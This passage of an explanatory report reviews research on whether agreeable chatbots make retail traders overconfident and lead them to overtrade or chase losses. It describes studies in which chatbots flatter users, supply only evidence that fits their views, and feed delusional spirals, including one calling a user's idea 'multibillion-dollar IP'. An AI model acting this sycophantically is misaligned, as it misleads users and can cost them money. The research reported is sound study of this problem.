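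FinGPT was instructed to explain the companies' results and to steer people back to them if they asked about something else. It was not instructed to give praise, and its replies had the same content in both formats. The rise in confidence came from interactivity, so a blunter chatbot would not necessarily prevent it.

The second experiment tested whether typing questions had caused the first experiment's result. All 120 students, also from accounting courses, asked FinGPT questions, but half used a clumsier version. It took 30 seconds to reply, showed one reply at a time without the typing effect, and mixed in material the student had not asked for. Users of the smoother version rated their ability at 6.66, compared with 6.13 for the others.

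Croom's third experiment is the most relevant to traders because its 389 participants had experience of investing in shares. They used FinGPT to examine a company called FitWear before saying how willing they were to invest in it. Half got simple questions, such as how much the company had sold in North America, and the other half got harder ones that required them to compare and interpret figures. With the harder questions, participants who chatted rated their ability to evaluate FitWear as an investment at 8.48 out of 11, compared with 7.89 for those who read fixed text. There was no clear difference with the simple questions. Users have more to take credit for when a tool does something they could not easily have done themselves.

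The result for willingness to invest is weaker. On a scale from 0 to 100, it was about 2.5 points higher with the chat version for both the harder and the simpler questions, whereas Croom had predicted a larger effect for the harder ones. He also estimated how much of the effect passed through people's opinion of their own ability. For the harder questions, this indirect effect was positive, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 4.9 points. But Croom randomized only the format, not how capable people felt, so participants may have felt more comfortable judging FitWear because they liked the look of it, rather than liking it because they felt able to judge it. They also had no money at stake.

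The chat format had a modest and statistically weak effect on self-rated ability to analyse financial information, raising it by about half a point in all three experiments, counting only the harder questions in the third. Croom used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. On two-sided tests, none of the three differences between chat and the less interactive format would pass the usual 5 percent threshold. Finding a similar effect three times makes chance a less likely explanation, though Croom ran all three experiments with nearly the same tool.

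People also misjudge their own performance outside finance. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports on research in which people using tools such as ChatGPT scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone, but consistently overestimated how well they had done.

These results support the worry that chatbots make investors overconfident, but not the claim that validation is the reason. Croom also cites earlier experiments in which searching the internet inflated people's view of what they knew, so a trader who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may only be replacing one source of inflated confidence with another.

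### Chatbots with instructions to agree

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that deliberately varied chatbots' agreement to test its effects. They involved 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to affirm some participants' views on gun control and to challenge others', and gave it no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs.

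*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot raised people's certainty in their views by 4 percentage points and made those views 2.7 points more extreme, while the challenging chatbot made views 2.3 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would. The experiment therefore shows that an agreeable chatbot can have these effects, but not that people were getting one by default. Developers may take particular care to keep their models neutral on subjects like gun control, which would make the default less agreeable there than on a trader's plan to buy call options.

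Affirming chatbots also made people more likely to think they were above average in intelligence, empathy and other desirable traits, even though discussing gun control gave them no information about how they compared with others. This overconfidence about rank is perhaps the most worrying result for traders. If agreement on one subject can improve people's general opinion of themselves, a chatbot that approves of a trade might make the user feel like a better trader without mentioning their skill.

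The second experiment, with 1,019 participants and GPT-5, turned to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third separated two parts of sycophancy, supplying facts and validating the user. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that it had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some of the affirming and challenging chatbots supplied facts, and others only agreed or disagreed. Views became more extreme with an affirming chatbot than with a challenging one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

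For the trader who likes the 100-dollar share, this suggests that a list of reasons for a jump would change the forecast more than a compliment would. The compliment might matter later, by making the trader more likely to return for another list. People also seem poor at noticing the problem. Participants saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, so they had little reason to discount what the affirming ones told them.

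A rise of 4 points in certainty is small, but many Americans have held their view on gun control for years. A trader may have formed an opinion about a share that morning, and agreement might strengthen a newer opinion more. Agreement had a larger effect in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where people discussed their own conflicts. A trading idea is personal in a similar way, but it would be a guess to say that the effect of agreement on traders falls between these two results.

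### How a careful reasoner can still go wrong

One-sided evidence can mislead even a trader who reasons carefully, without any vanity or wishful thinking. Suppose the trader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the share will end the week at 107, and that otherwise it will stay below 105. The 1,000 dollars' worth of calls would be worth 2,000 dollars in the first case and nothing in the second, so on average the bet breaks even. The trader mentions the idea to a chatbot, which gives five arguments for the jump and three against.

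The trader treats the arguments as independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. This means that an argument for the jump is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the jump is coming as if it is not, and the reverse for an argument against. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, then says to multiply the odds by 1.5 for each argument in favour and divide by 1.5 for each one against. The odds were 1 to 1, so they become

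1.5⁵ / 1.5³ = 1.5² = 2.25,

which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 69 percent. At 69 percent, the calls appear to have an expected profit of about 385 dollars.

But suppose the chatbot would have given five arguments against the jump and three in favour if the trader had been expecting a fall. Then the trader would hear five to three in favour of their own view whether or not the jump was coming, so the count has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the trader should still be at 50 percent. Asking for more arguments makes the error worse, because another five for and three against would take the trader's belief to 84 percent, when it should still be 50.

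The arguments may contain useful information even if the number on each side does not. A trader who can judge them might notice that one of the three objections is decisive, or that all five supporting points restate the same news story. Someone who asks because they cannot judge the arguments is more likely to go by the overall impression.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a general version of this result. An agreeable source supplies examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, rather than examples drawn from the world as it is. If users mistake these for unbiased examples, each user grows more confident in their own hypothesis, but the average belief across all users does not change. Some traders would become sure of a rise and others sure of a fall, and as a group they would be no better informed. A chatbot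 that was bullish by default would also shift the average.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In each of two further rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence and they guessed again. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Every sequence was supposed to follow the true rule, but the researchers varied how the chatbot chose it.

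| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without instructions, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as a chatbot that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Participants became slightly more confident, and very few found the rule. In another condition, the chatbot was told to praise people's thinking but not which sequences to choose, and 11.8 percent of participants found the rule. As in the political experiments, the choice of evidence seems to have mattered at least as much as the praise.

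The large fall in confidence with random sequences partly reflects good reasoning, since many of those sequences contradicted people's guesses. The exact difference is also less reliable because 16 percent of people in that condition dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2 percent of those shown sequences that fitted their guesses. A puzzle about even numbers is very different from a stock market, but traders do ask similar questions. Someone who believes that a company's shares always jump after its results might ask for past examples. A chatbot that listed the four times this happened and omitted the six times it did not would also be selecting only the evidence that fits the trader's belief.

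A small bias can build up over a long conversation. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who start at 50 percent on a yes-or-no question and update perfectly by Bayes' rule. In each round, the user states an opinion, picking each answer with the probability they currently assign to it. The chatbot sees two new facts and reports one of them. Each fact points to the right answer 60 percent of the time and the wrong one 40 percent, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as in the trader's case.

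The simulated chatbot is sycophantic in a fraction *π* of its replies. In those, it reports whichever of the two facts best supports the opinion the user has just stated, or makes something up if neither does. In the rest, it reports one of the two facts at random. A user who begins to lean towards the wrong answer states it more often, and so gets more support for it. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as catastrophic if the user becomes 99 percent sure of the wrong answer within 100 rounds. A user who trusts the chatbot becomes that sure after hearing only twelve more facts for the wrong answer than against it.

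Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy (*π*). Catastrophes were very rare with an impartial chatbot. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, they happened in half of all conversations, because the user ended up convinced of whichever answer they mentioned first. Even at a *π* of 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put sycophancy in real models at 50 to 70 percent. Anthropic's figure of 9 percent is based on a narrower definition.

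Two remedies reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A chatbot that reported only true facts misled fewer users, but it could still mislead them by choosing which facts to report. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, and worked best against extreme sycophancy, which is easy to spot. Users remained vulnerable to moderate sycophancy. With both remedies, catastrophes were rarer than among unsuspecting users. However, warned users did worse against a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than against one that made things up, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of bias.

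The United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* illustrates the model with the example of a user who thinks they have found a secret pattern in stock-market data. Real chatbots have encouraged ideas of this kind. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who had been through delusional spirals and found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5 percent of messages. One chatbot called a user's insight "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Because the study examined conversations that had gone wrong, it cannot show how common such conversations are.

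Speculators have some protection that the simulated users lack, because they also get evidence from the market. A one-week call option pays off or expires worthless within days, whether or not the chatbot liked the trade. Such frequent results should help correct a trader's beliefs, whereas opinions about gun control get no such correction. But a trader can lose 1,000 dollars within that week, and in Gervais and Odean's model, traders with frequent results still become overconfident because they give themselves too much credit for the good ones.

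### Experiments with traders' own money

None of these experiments tested flattery of traders about trades they were making with their own money. Croom studied investors but did not vary flattery, and Rathje and colleagues varied agreement, but on politics. *The Double-Edged Mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer in one respect, because its 374 participants made investment decisions with real payoffs. Participants with access to a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and to stay invested, though staying invested is often a good decision for a saver. The study compared having a chatbot with having a search engine or no extra source of information, so it cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of useful explanations.

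Other researchers are now studying choices rather than beliefs, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a project that will measure how sycophancy affects the quality of people's decisions. Its researchers suspect that the effect depends on the person, and that people with little confidence or expertise may gain from relying more on an agreeable chatbot. This is plausible for investing too, since encouragement might help someone who doesn't speculate and keeps all their savings in cash because they feel unqualified to buy a fund.

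Researchers have studied the sense of control even less than confidence. Croom asked participants about their control over a chatbot's replies, not over a share price. Researchers could easily repeat the London key-pressing test with traders who had just discussed a trade with an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one or nobody.

Researchers could test the second premise directly by giving speculators the same facts about their planned trades and adding validation for a randomly chosen half of the speculators. Before and after each conversation, participants would estimate the chance that the trade will make money, their rank among other traders and how much of the result is up to them. The researchers could then compare the estimates with what happened. The test would have to last for months to show whether an agreeable chatbot keeps a trader's confidence from falling after it has risen, since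 a single winning week can raise it more than any chatbot.

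## Overtrading

Overconfidence costs traders money only when it changes what they do. Account records going back to the 1980s suggest that most people who trade often lose money by doing so, as the fourth premise requires. The evidence that chatbots make people trade more comes mainly from ChatGPT outages, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

### How much trading is too much

Overtrading means trading so often that the expected gain from the extra trades does not cover their cost. It cannot be identified from the number of trades alone. Someone who makes four badly chosen trades a year may be overtrading, and someone who makes 500 is not if they reliably earn more than each trade costs.

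People also trade for reasons other than profit. A saver whose shares have grown from 60 to 75 percent of their savings may sell some to restore the original mix (rebalancing). Others sell to pay a bill or reduce their tax, and some people trade for fun and accept the cost.

For someone trying to profit, the cost sets a minimum level of skill. Suppose a round trip, meaning a purchase and the later sale, costs 0.3 percent of the amount traded, and the price moves 1 percent up or down in between. A trader who picks the right direction with probability *p* has an expected profit, in percent, of

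*p* − (1 − *p*) − 0.3 = 2*p* − 1.3,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.65. Take the overconfident trader who is 90 percent sure of predictions that come true 60 percent of the time. This trader expects to make 0.5 percent on each round trip but loses 0.1 percent on average, so the more they trade, the more they lose.

*Do Investors Trade Too Much?* (Odean, 1999) examined 10,000 customer accounts at an American discount broker from 1987 to 1993. Discount brokers did not advise their customers, so no salesperson was pushing them to trade. Commissions were high, and Odean estimated that selling one share and buying another cost 5.9 percent on average, so the new share had to outperform the old one by at least that much to justify the switch. Over the following year, the shares customers bought returned 5.7 percent on average and the shares they sold returned 9.0 percent, so switching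 would have lowered their returns even if trading had been free.

Odean then removed most of the trades that people might have made for other reasons, such as raising cash, realizing tax losses, rebalancing or reducing risk. He kept only cases in which a customer sold an entire holding at a profit and bought shares in a company of similar or smaller size within three weeks. The gap grew from 3.3 to 5.8 percentage points.

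Odean concludes that these investors misread information as well as trusting it too much. A trader who is only overconfident in a sound but weak signal should lose no more than the trading costs. A chatbot that increases this overconfidence might therefore cost the trader only that much, but one that reinforces a misreading could cost considerably more.

### How costs add up

If an account is fully turned over *n* times a year and each round trip costs a fraction *c* of the amount traded, trading costs alone consume

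1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

of it. With leverage, the trader pays the cost on the whole position, so *c* becomes *L* × *c* when measured against the trader's own stake. The table uses a cost of 0.3 percent and leaves out interest and any gains or losses from price moves.

| Round trips per year | Share of account lost, no leverage | Share of account lost, position four times the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.5% | 13.5% |
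| 60 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| 72 | 19.5% | 58.1% |

If a trader's choices were no better than chance, the costs of 60 round trips in a year, a little more than one a week, would shrink a 10,000-dollar account to about 8,350 dollars. To break even, the trader would have to earn nearly 20 percent before costs.

The 0.3 percent cost is only an illustration. Many brokers no longer charge commission, and the gap between buying and selling prices can be much smaller than that for a large company's shares, but it is usually much wider for options. Suppose the trader buys 1,000 dollars' worth of one-week calls at 1 dollar each and could immediately resell them for only 95 cents. Making this trade every week, and selling before the calls expire, costs about 2,600 dollars a year, or roughly a quarter of the account.

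### Households that traded the most

The best-known study of overtrading, *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000), followed 66,465 American households with accounts at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9 percent a year, while the average household earned 16.4 percent and the households that traded most earned 11.4 percent. At those rates, $10,000 would grow over six years to about $26,900 in the market and $19,100 in a heavy trader's account. The heavy traders may not have noticed the difference, because 11.4 percent a year looks good unless it is compared with the market's return.

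Households that trade a lot may differ from others in many ways, so this gap does not prove that confidence caused the trading. *Boys will be Boys* (Barber and Odean, 2001) compared men with women to get closer to the cause, since psychologists had found men to be more overconfident about finance. In more than 35,000 households, men traded 45 percent more than women. Trading lowered men's net returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72. The test is indirect because nobody measured these investors' confidence, and men may also trade more because they enjoy it more. Even if confidence explained the whole difference in returns lost to trading, it would cost 0.93 percentage points a year, or 93 dollars on a 10,000-dollar account. The cost could be far higher for someone using leverage or options than for these ordinary investors.

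The closest historical parallel to chatbots is the move from telephone to online trading. In *Online Investors*, Barber and Odean (2002) studied 1,607 investors who switched in the 1990s. Before switching, they beat the market by more than 2 percent a year. Afterwards they traded more often and more speculatively, and trailed the market by more than 3 percent. The end of a lucky run before the switch can explain only part of this fall, because it should have returned them to average results, and the average household in the 2000 study trailed the market by only 1.5 percentage points. Barber and Odean found that lower costs, faster trades and easier access did not explain the change, and they suggest that going online fed investors' overconfidence and their illusions of knowledge and control. Chatbots raise much the same worry, although online trading had this effect without flattering investors.

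These studies probably overstate what the same amount of share trading would cost today. *The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) attributes most of the losses in the household accounts to trading costs, and commissions have since fallen sharply. But the poor choices Odean found would be just as expensive without commissions.

### Day traders and leveraged bets

Day traders buy and sell the same share within a day, so hardly any of them can be trading to rebalance a portfolio or raise cash. Barber and colleagues had records of every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006. About 450,000 people day-traded in an average year. Among the 277,000 who traded more than about US$20,000 in a year, roughly one in five beat the market after fees.

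Some of those winners were lucky, so the researchers ranked traders by one year's results and tracked their performance the next year. Only about 4,000 people, fewer than 1 percent of day traders, belonged to groups that went on to make reliable profits after costs. The top 500 earned 0.38 percent a day after fees on their day trades. Traders with a record of losses went on to lose 0.29 percent a day, with 0.12 points due to bad choices and the rest to costs. Frequent trading can therefore be very profitable, but hardly anyone who tries it has the skill. Past results best predicted success, followed by concentrating on a few shares.

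*Learning fast or slow* found that experienced day traders with a history of losses were nearly as likely to keep trading as profitable ones. When the study grouped traders by experience and past profit, 97 percent were in groups with predictable losses.

In *Day Trading for a Living?* (2020), Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti found a similar pattern in Brazil. They followed people who began day-trading stock-index futures (leveraged contracts on the whole market) between 2013 and 2015. Of those who traded for more than 300 days, 97 percent lost money and 1.1 percent earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage.

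Regulators report heavy losses on other leveraged products. India's market regulator, SEBI, reported in July 2025 that about 91 percent of individuals who traded equity derivatives, such as options on shares, lost money in the year to March 2025. The traders' combined net loss was about 1.06 trillion rupees. This total matters because option buyers may lose small amounts often and occasionally win a large one, so a high share of losers does not by itself show that traders lost money overall. In 2018, the European securities regulator ESMA restricted contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on a price change, settled in cash. It cited national studies in which 74 to 89 percent of retail accounts lost money.

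A single leveraged bet can empty an account, so not every trader who loses money is overtrading. Still, a chatbot that persuaded a typical retail trader to make more short-term trades would probably cost them money. The fourth premise is strong for speculators, though the loss per trade depends heavily on what they trade.

### What happened when ChatGPT went down

Some researchers have tested whether chatbots increase trading by studying hours when ChatGPT unexpectedly stopped working. If people trade less during an outage than at the same time on other days, they were probably using ChatGPT to trade. A server fault should have nothing to do with the stock market, so it resembles an experiment that takes the tool away at random. Comparing chatbot users with other traders would not show whether chatbots increase trading, because keen traders may be quicker to try new tools.

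Researchers had already used outages to study brokers. *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* (2022) found that shares popular with retail traders became less volatile and easier to trade when Robinhood was down. The opposite happened when traditional brokers were down. The effect of more retail trading seems to depend on which retail traders are doing it.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, applied the method to ChatGPT and found that total trading volume in American shares fell significantly during outages. They used eight outages between February and August 2023, averaging about two hours. Two articles from Singapore Management University, where the researchers worked, report the size of the fall differently. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at about 10 percent, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock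 market* puts it at about 6 percent.

Chong reports that volume dropped only after about half an hour, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to make sense of information rather than to place orders. The drop was larger for companies with fresh news. It was also larger among institutions than among retail traders, so much of the effect may have little to do with retail traders.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) looked at retail traders specifically. It used 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with trading hours for between 16 minutes and six and a half hours. For 2,340 American stocks, it compared five-minute periods during each outage with the same periods on the five previous trading days. Public trade records do not identify the traders, so the study picked out retail trades by their prices, which brokers' trading partners typically improve by a small fraction of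 a cent for retail customers.

Retail trading volume fell by 5.6 percent during outages, and the number of retail trades fell by 6.3 percent. Both results are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and they held when the study excluded days with company news or major economic announcements. The same test on the day before each outage, when there should be no effect, gave a result that was not statistically significant, but the estimated fall in trades was still more than half as large as the fall during outages. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from quiet spells in the market.

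A fall of 6 percent also seems large given how few people used chatbots for investing. In the 2024 survey by Blankespoor and colleagues, about 15 percent of retail investors did so at least weekly. If those people made 15 percent of retail trades, they would have had to cut their trading by about 40 percent during an outage to produce the fall that He measured. The result is easier to believe if chatbot users trade much more than other investors. But some users may have switched to Claude or Gemini, which would make the true effect of having a chatbot larger than the measured one.

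### Better information or shared overreaction

Cheng, Lin and Zhao think that ChatGPT helped people trade on better information, while He thinks that it helped retail traders overreact together. Both studies found similar effects during ChatGPT outages, when trades moved prices less and prices were less volatile.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao suggest that trades move prices less while ChatGPT is down because fewer well-informed people are trading. A firm that quotes prices to buyers and sellers risks losing money to better-informed traders, so prices move further when such traders are active. The researchers also found that trading with ChatGPT's help made share prices more informative about companies in the long run. The calmer market suggests to He that a crowd had temporarily dispersed. During outages, retail traders were also more inclined to buy after overnight falls and sell after rises, which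 steadies prices.

If people sell because they have learned something, the price should fall and stay down, whereas after an overreaction it should recover. He found signs of overreaction in retail selling. Normally, heavy selling preceded further price falls over the next few minutes and then a recovery over three to five days. During ChatGPT outages this reversal was weaker, which would make sense if the chatbot had been contributing to the overreaction.

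The statistical support is thin. The study measured how outages changed the link between selling and later returns over seven periods, from five minutes to five days. Six of the seven changes pass only the 10 percent threshold, and the five-day change doesn't pass even that. If ChatGPT had no effect, about one test in ten would pass that threshold by chance. The periods also overlap, so six similar results are much weaker evidence than six independent ones. The evidence is somewhat stronger when the study removes the part of the selling that earlier orders and price moves can explain. The three-day change then passes the 1 percent threshold. The effect was also weaker for companies with a lot of recent news, where the study predicts that ChatGPT's answers vary more.

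The results for buying suggest the opposite. The paper reports no significant effect of outages on buying, but one of the seven changes, the one over three days, is significant at the 1 percent level. Heavy retail buying during outages preceded worse returns than heavy buying at other times, as if people chose better with ChatGPT than without it. This could also be chance, since the other six changes for buying are not significant. But it is no weaker than the evidence on selling, and it fits the explanation based on better information.

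The evidence that ChatGPT made retail traders act alike is also mixed. During ChatGPT outages, shares moved together less and the balance between retail buying and selling varied slightly more. But orders were no less one-sided, and they should have been if ChatGPT had been causing traders to herd. Market-wide volatility was also 27.5 percent lower during outages. Losing 6 percent of retail trades seems unlikely to calm the whole market that much, so the outages may have fallen in quieter hours, which could easily happen with only 21 of them.

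Two other studies partly support the more favourable reading. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the 1.7 million Chinese stock queries described earlier and found that chatbot use went along with more informed trading. Users also gave better feedback to answers with more accurate trading signals and were more likely to continue, so they were not rewarding confidence alone. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which retail trades began to follow an AI measure of sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT came out. The link disappeared during ChatGPT outages. This shows that retail traders acted on something like ChatGPT's reading of the news, but not whether they profited.

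Both readings could be right about different people. Professionals with fresh company news may use ChatGPT to understand it faster, while some retail traders use it to react to prices. The case for better information is stronger for the market as a whole, but the outages do not show which reading is right for retail speculators.

### Why more trading need not mean overtrading

Even a precise estimate of extra trading would not establish that investors overtraded. Some of the extra trades may have been rebalancing that investors needed help to plan, and others may have been profitable. *Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which access to AI can both raise trading volume and make prices more informative.

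An outage may also only delay trades. Someone who cannot reach ChatGPT at noon may place the same order the next morning. In that case people trade less during the outage, but ChatGPT has not increased the number of trades they make in a year. Data from individual accounts could show whether people caught up later and how their trades turned out. The paper acknowledges that it had neither account data nor people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it could not connect anyone's trades to their use of ChatGPT.

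The two outage studies also don't isolate validation. When ChatGPT goes down, traders lose its summaries and explanations along with any encouragement, so the fall in trading measures their combined effect. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 offers a better comparison, because it made ChatGPT more agreeable while people kept access to it. If retail trading rose when the update arrived and fell after OpenAI withdrew it, flattery would be a plausible cause. But the update lasted only days, and a small effect would be hard to detect among ordinary market movements.

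### When many traders ask the same chatbot

If many traders use the same chatbot, they could also lose more on each extra trade. If thousands of them ask about a share on the same morning and get similar encouragement to buy, their orders push up the price they pay. If they later sell together, they push it down again.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimates how much variety of opinion would survive if millions of investors relied on a few AI models. Let *H* measure how concentrated the market for chatbots is, from near 0 for many equal providers to 1 for a single one. Let *ρ* be the share of the variation in models' views that is common to all providers, and *h* the share of the variation in advice that reflects the individual client. With very many clients, the number of effectively independent investors is

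*N* = 1 / ((1 − *h*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*)).

In September 2026 one provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use, which makes *H* about 0.66. With *ρ* at 0.48 and *h* at 0.4, *N* is about 2.0, so millions of investors would have about as much variety of opinion as two independent people. Even if use were spread evenly over countless providers, *N* would rise only to about 3.5.

Sycophancy should work against this kind of herding, because it reinforces each user's own opinion. In Kohli's formula, that would mean a larger *h*, and raising *h* from 0.4 to 0.7 would double *N* to about 4. A bullish default would instead push everyone in the same direction. So if He is right that ChatGPT made retail traders think alike, its answers probably mattered more than its agreement with individual users.

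Disagreement between chatbots may also increase trading, because it can lead some users to buy what others want to sell. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, asked six language models how news headlines from 2023 and 2024 would affect share prices. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models rated the news as good for the next day's share price, while OpenAI's and Google's rated it as bad. Across all the headlines, a one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement between models was associated with 4.6 percent more abnormal trading volume the next day. Retail buying and selling both rose, with little change in the balance between them. News that divides language models probably divides people too, so the models may not have caused the extra trading. But sycophancy could produce the same pattern by strengthening users' opposing views.

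AI agents that trade automatically add the risk that many of them may sell at once. In Kohli's simulations, market-wide selling came from automatic rules that responded to the same price moves at the same time, such as instructions to sell after a large loss. Shared opinions led investors to crowd into particular shares but did not cause market-wide selling. Kohli estimates that AI agents managing a tenth of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. Robinhood's agent accounts are still far too small to have such an effect. In the simulations, varying the rules, spreading trades over several days and limiting agents' share of trading together reduced the most extreme selling by 63 percent. Using a wider range of AI providers made almost no difference.

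## Loss-chasing and gambling-like trading

Many retail traders hold losing positions they had planned to close, and they did so years before ChatGPT existed. No experiment appears to have tested whether an agreeable chatbot makes this more common.

### What counts as chasing

*The Chase*, the sociologist Henry Lesieur's book on the careers of compulsive gamblers, describes people who bet to win back what they had lost, borrowed when the money ran out, and then had to win enough to repay the debt as well.

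DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists chasing among its nine criteria for gambling disorder. Chasing means often returning another day to get even after losing money. Clinicians diagnose the disorder when a person meets at least four of the nine within a year and the gambling causes significant impairment or distress.

Gamblers who return another day to win back losses are chasing between sessions. They also chase within a session, by playing on or raising their stakes when they had meant to stop. Cryptocurrency markets never close, so a trading session there ends only when the trader decides to stop.

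Buying more of a share after its price falls is not always loss-chasing. A trader who decided at the outset to buy half the shares at 100 dollars and half at 95 is averaging down. This can still be a bad idea because the price may keep falling, but the plan limits the total purchase, and the size of the second purchase does not depend on how much the trader wants to win back.

Savers who rebalance also buy after a fall, but they choose the amount to restore their target mix rather than to win the money back. For example, a saver with 10,000 dollars who wants 60 percent in shares holds 6,000 dollars' worth. If the shares fall by 10 percent, they are worth 5,400 dollars out of a total of 9,400, and the saver buys 240 dollars' worth to return to 60 percent.

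Holding a losing investment for too long is harder to separate from chasing. Some investors hold on because they have forgotten about the account, others because they hate admitting a mistake or expect a recovery. It becomes chasing when someone leaves the money at risk to get back to even, for instance by cancelling an order that would have closed the position.

A useful test for loss-chasing is whether someone with the same money and information, but no loss, would make the same decision. Trading records don't show people's reasons, so researchers have to infer them from the timing and size of the risks people take.

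### Paper losses and realised losses

Even professional traders chase losses within a day. *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (Coval and Shumway, 2005) studied proprietary traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, who trade for profit rather than on behalf of clients. After losing money in the morning, these traders regularly took above-average risks in the afternoon. They bought at higher prices and sold at lower ones than had been available shortly before. Other traders seem to have recognised that these orders weren't based on new information. This suggests that the losing traders counted each day separately and wanted to finish it ahead. A brokerage app that displays the day's gain or loss might lead retail traders to do the same.

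Some earlier experiments found that people took less risk after a loss, the opposite of loss-chasing. *The Realization Effect* (Imas, 2016) reconciles the findings by separating paper losses from realised ones. People took more risk after a paper loss but avoided risk after a realised loss of the same size.

People judge a new bet together with any loss that is still open. A trader with a paper loss of $500 sees a bet that could win $500 as a way to break even. Once the trader has sold, they judge the same bet separately from the earlier loss, as a chance to gain or lose another $500.

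Investors also seem to treat realised losses differently when they did not choose when to sell. *Fully Closed* examined what investors did with the money they received when a mutual fund shut down. They were less inclined to reinvest it after a loss than after a gain, and neither tax nor rebalancing explains the difference.

Loss-chasing also depends on the skew of the bet. *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (Nielsen, 2019) used negatively skewed gambles, which usually bring a small gain but occasionally a large loss. People took less risk after losing, and it made little difference whether the loss was realized or on paper. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, who extended Imas's test to gains, also found no loss-chasing with negatively skewed gambles. These findings offer speculators little reassurance, because a one-week call option has the opposite skew.

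### Traders who planned to cut their losses

The best evidence on retail traders comes from a broker that made its customers state their plans. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) analysed trades in contracts for difference, mostly on currencies, by 187,521 people in more than 150 countries between 2013 and 2015. To open a position, a customer had to set a gain limit and a loss limit, and the broker closed the position automatically if the price reached either one. Customers could move the limits or close the position themselves at any time, and the broker recorded every change.

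About 46 percent of the traders usually set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, so they planned to accept small losses while waiting for larger gains. Another 32 percent usually did the reverse, and the remaining 22 percent usually kept the broker's default of equal limits.

When a position was losing, traders most often moved the loss limit further away. When it was winning, they most often closed it before it reached the gain limit. The median position used 100 times leverage. Measured against the trader's own stake, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit. At closing, the median loss limit was 5.5 points larger than the gain limit. Fewer than 40 percent of positions closed at a loss, but the losses were much larger than the gains.

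The median position lasted only 3.6 hours, which leaves little time for news about the currency to explain why a trader moved a loss limit. Heimer and colleagues also ran experiments in which participants had nothing new to learn. In the main one, 295 people could make repeated 50-cent bets at even odds and stop whenever they liked. Some had to set binding limits before they started. More than 80 percent of their plans set a smaller limit for losses than for gains, and the average gain limit was over three times the loss limit. Participants who were free to decide as they went did the opposite, stopping more readily after a win than after a loss.

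These participants knew the odds exactly. A few may still have felt that they could influence the outcome, but most had little reason to be overconfident about the next bet, and they chased anyway. This complicates the argument that validation from a chatbot leads to chasing by raising a trader's confidence or sense of control. A chatbot that made traders less confident might not stop them from chasing. A chatbot might also encourage traders to chase without raising their confidence, by approving of the decision to abandon the plan.

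Imas's distinction between paper and realised losses may explain why traders move their loss limits. Hitting a limit turns a paper loss into a realised one, and people tend to become more careful after that. Moving the limit keeps the loss on paper and lets the trader keep hoping to break even.

### Why doubling up looks like good advice

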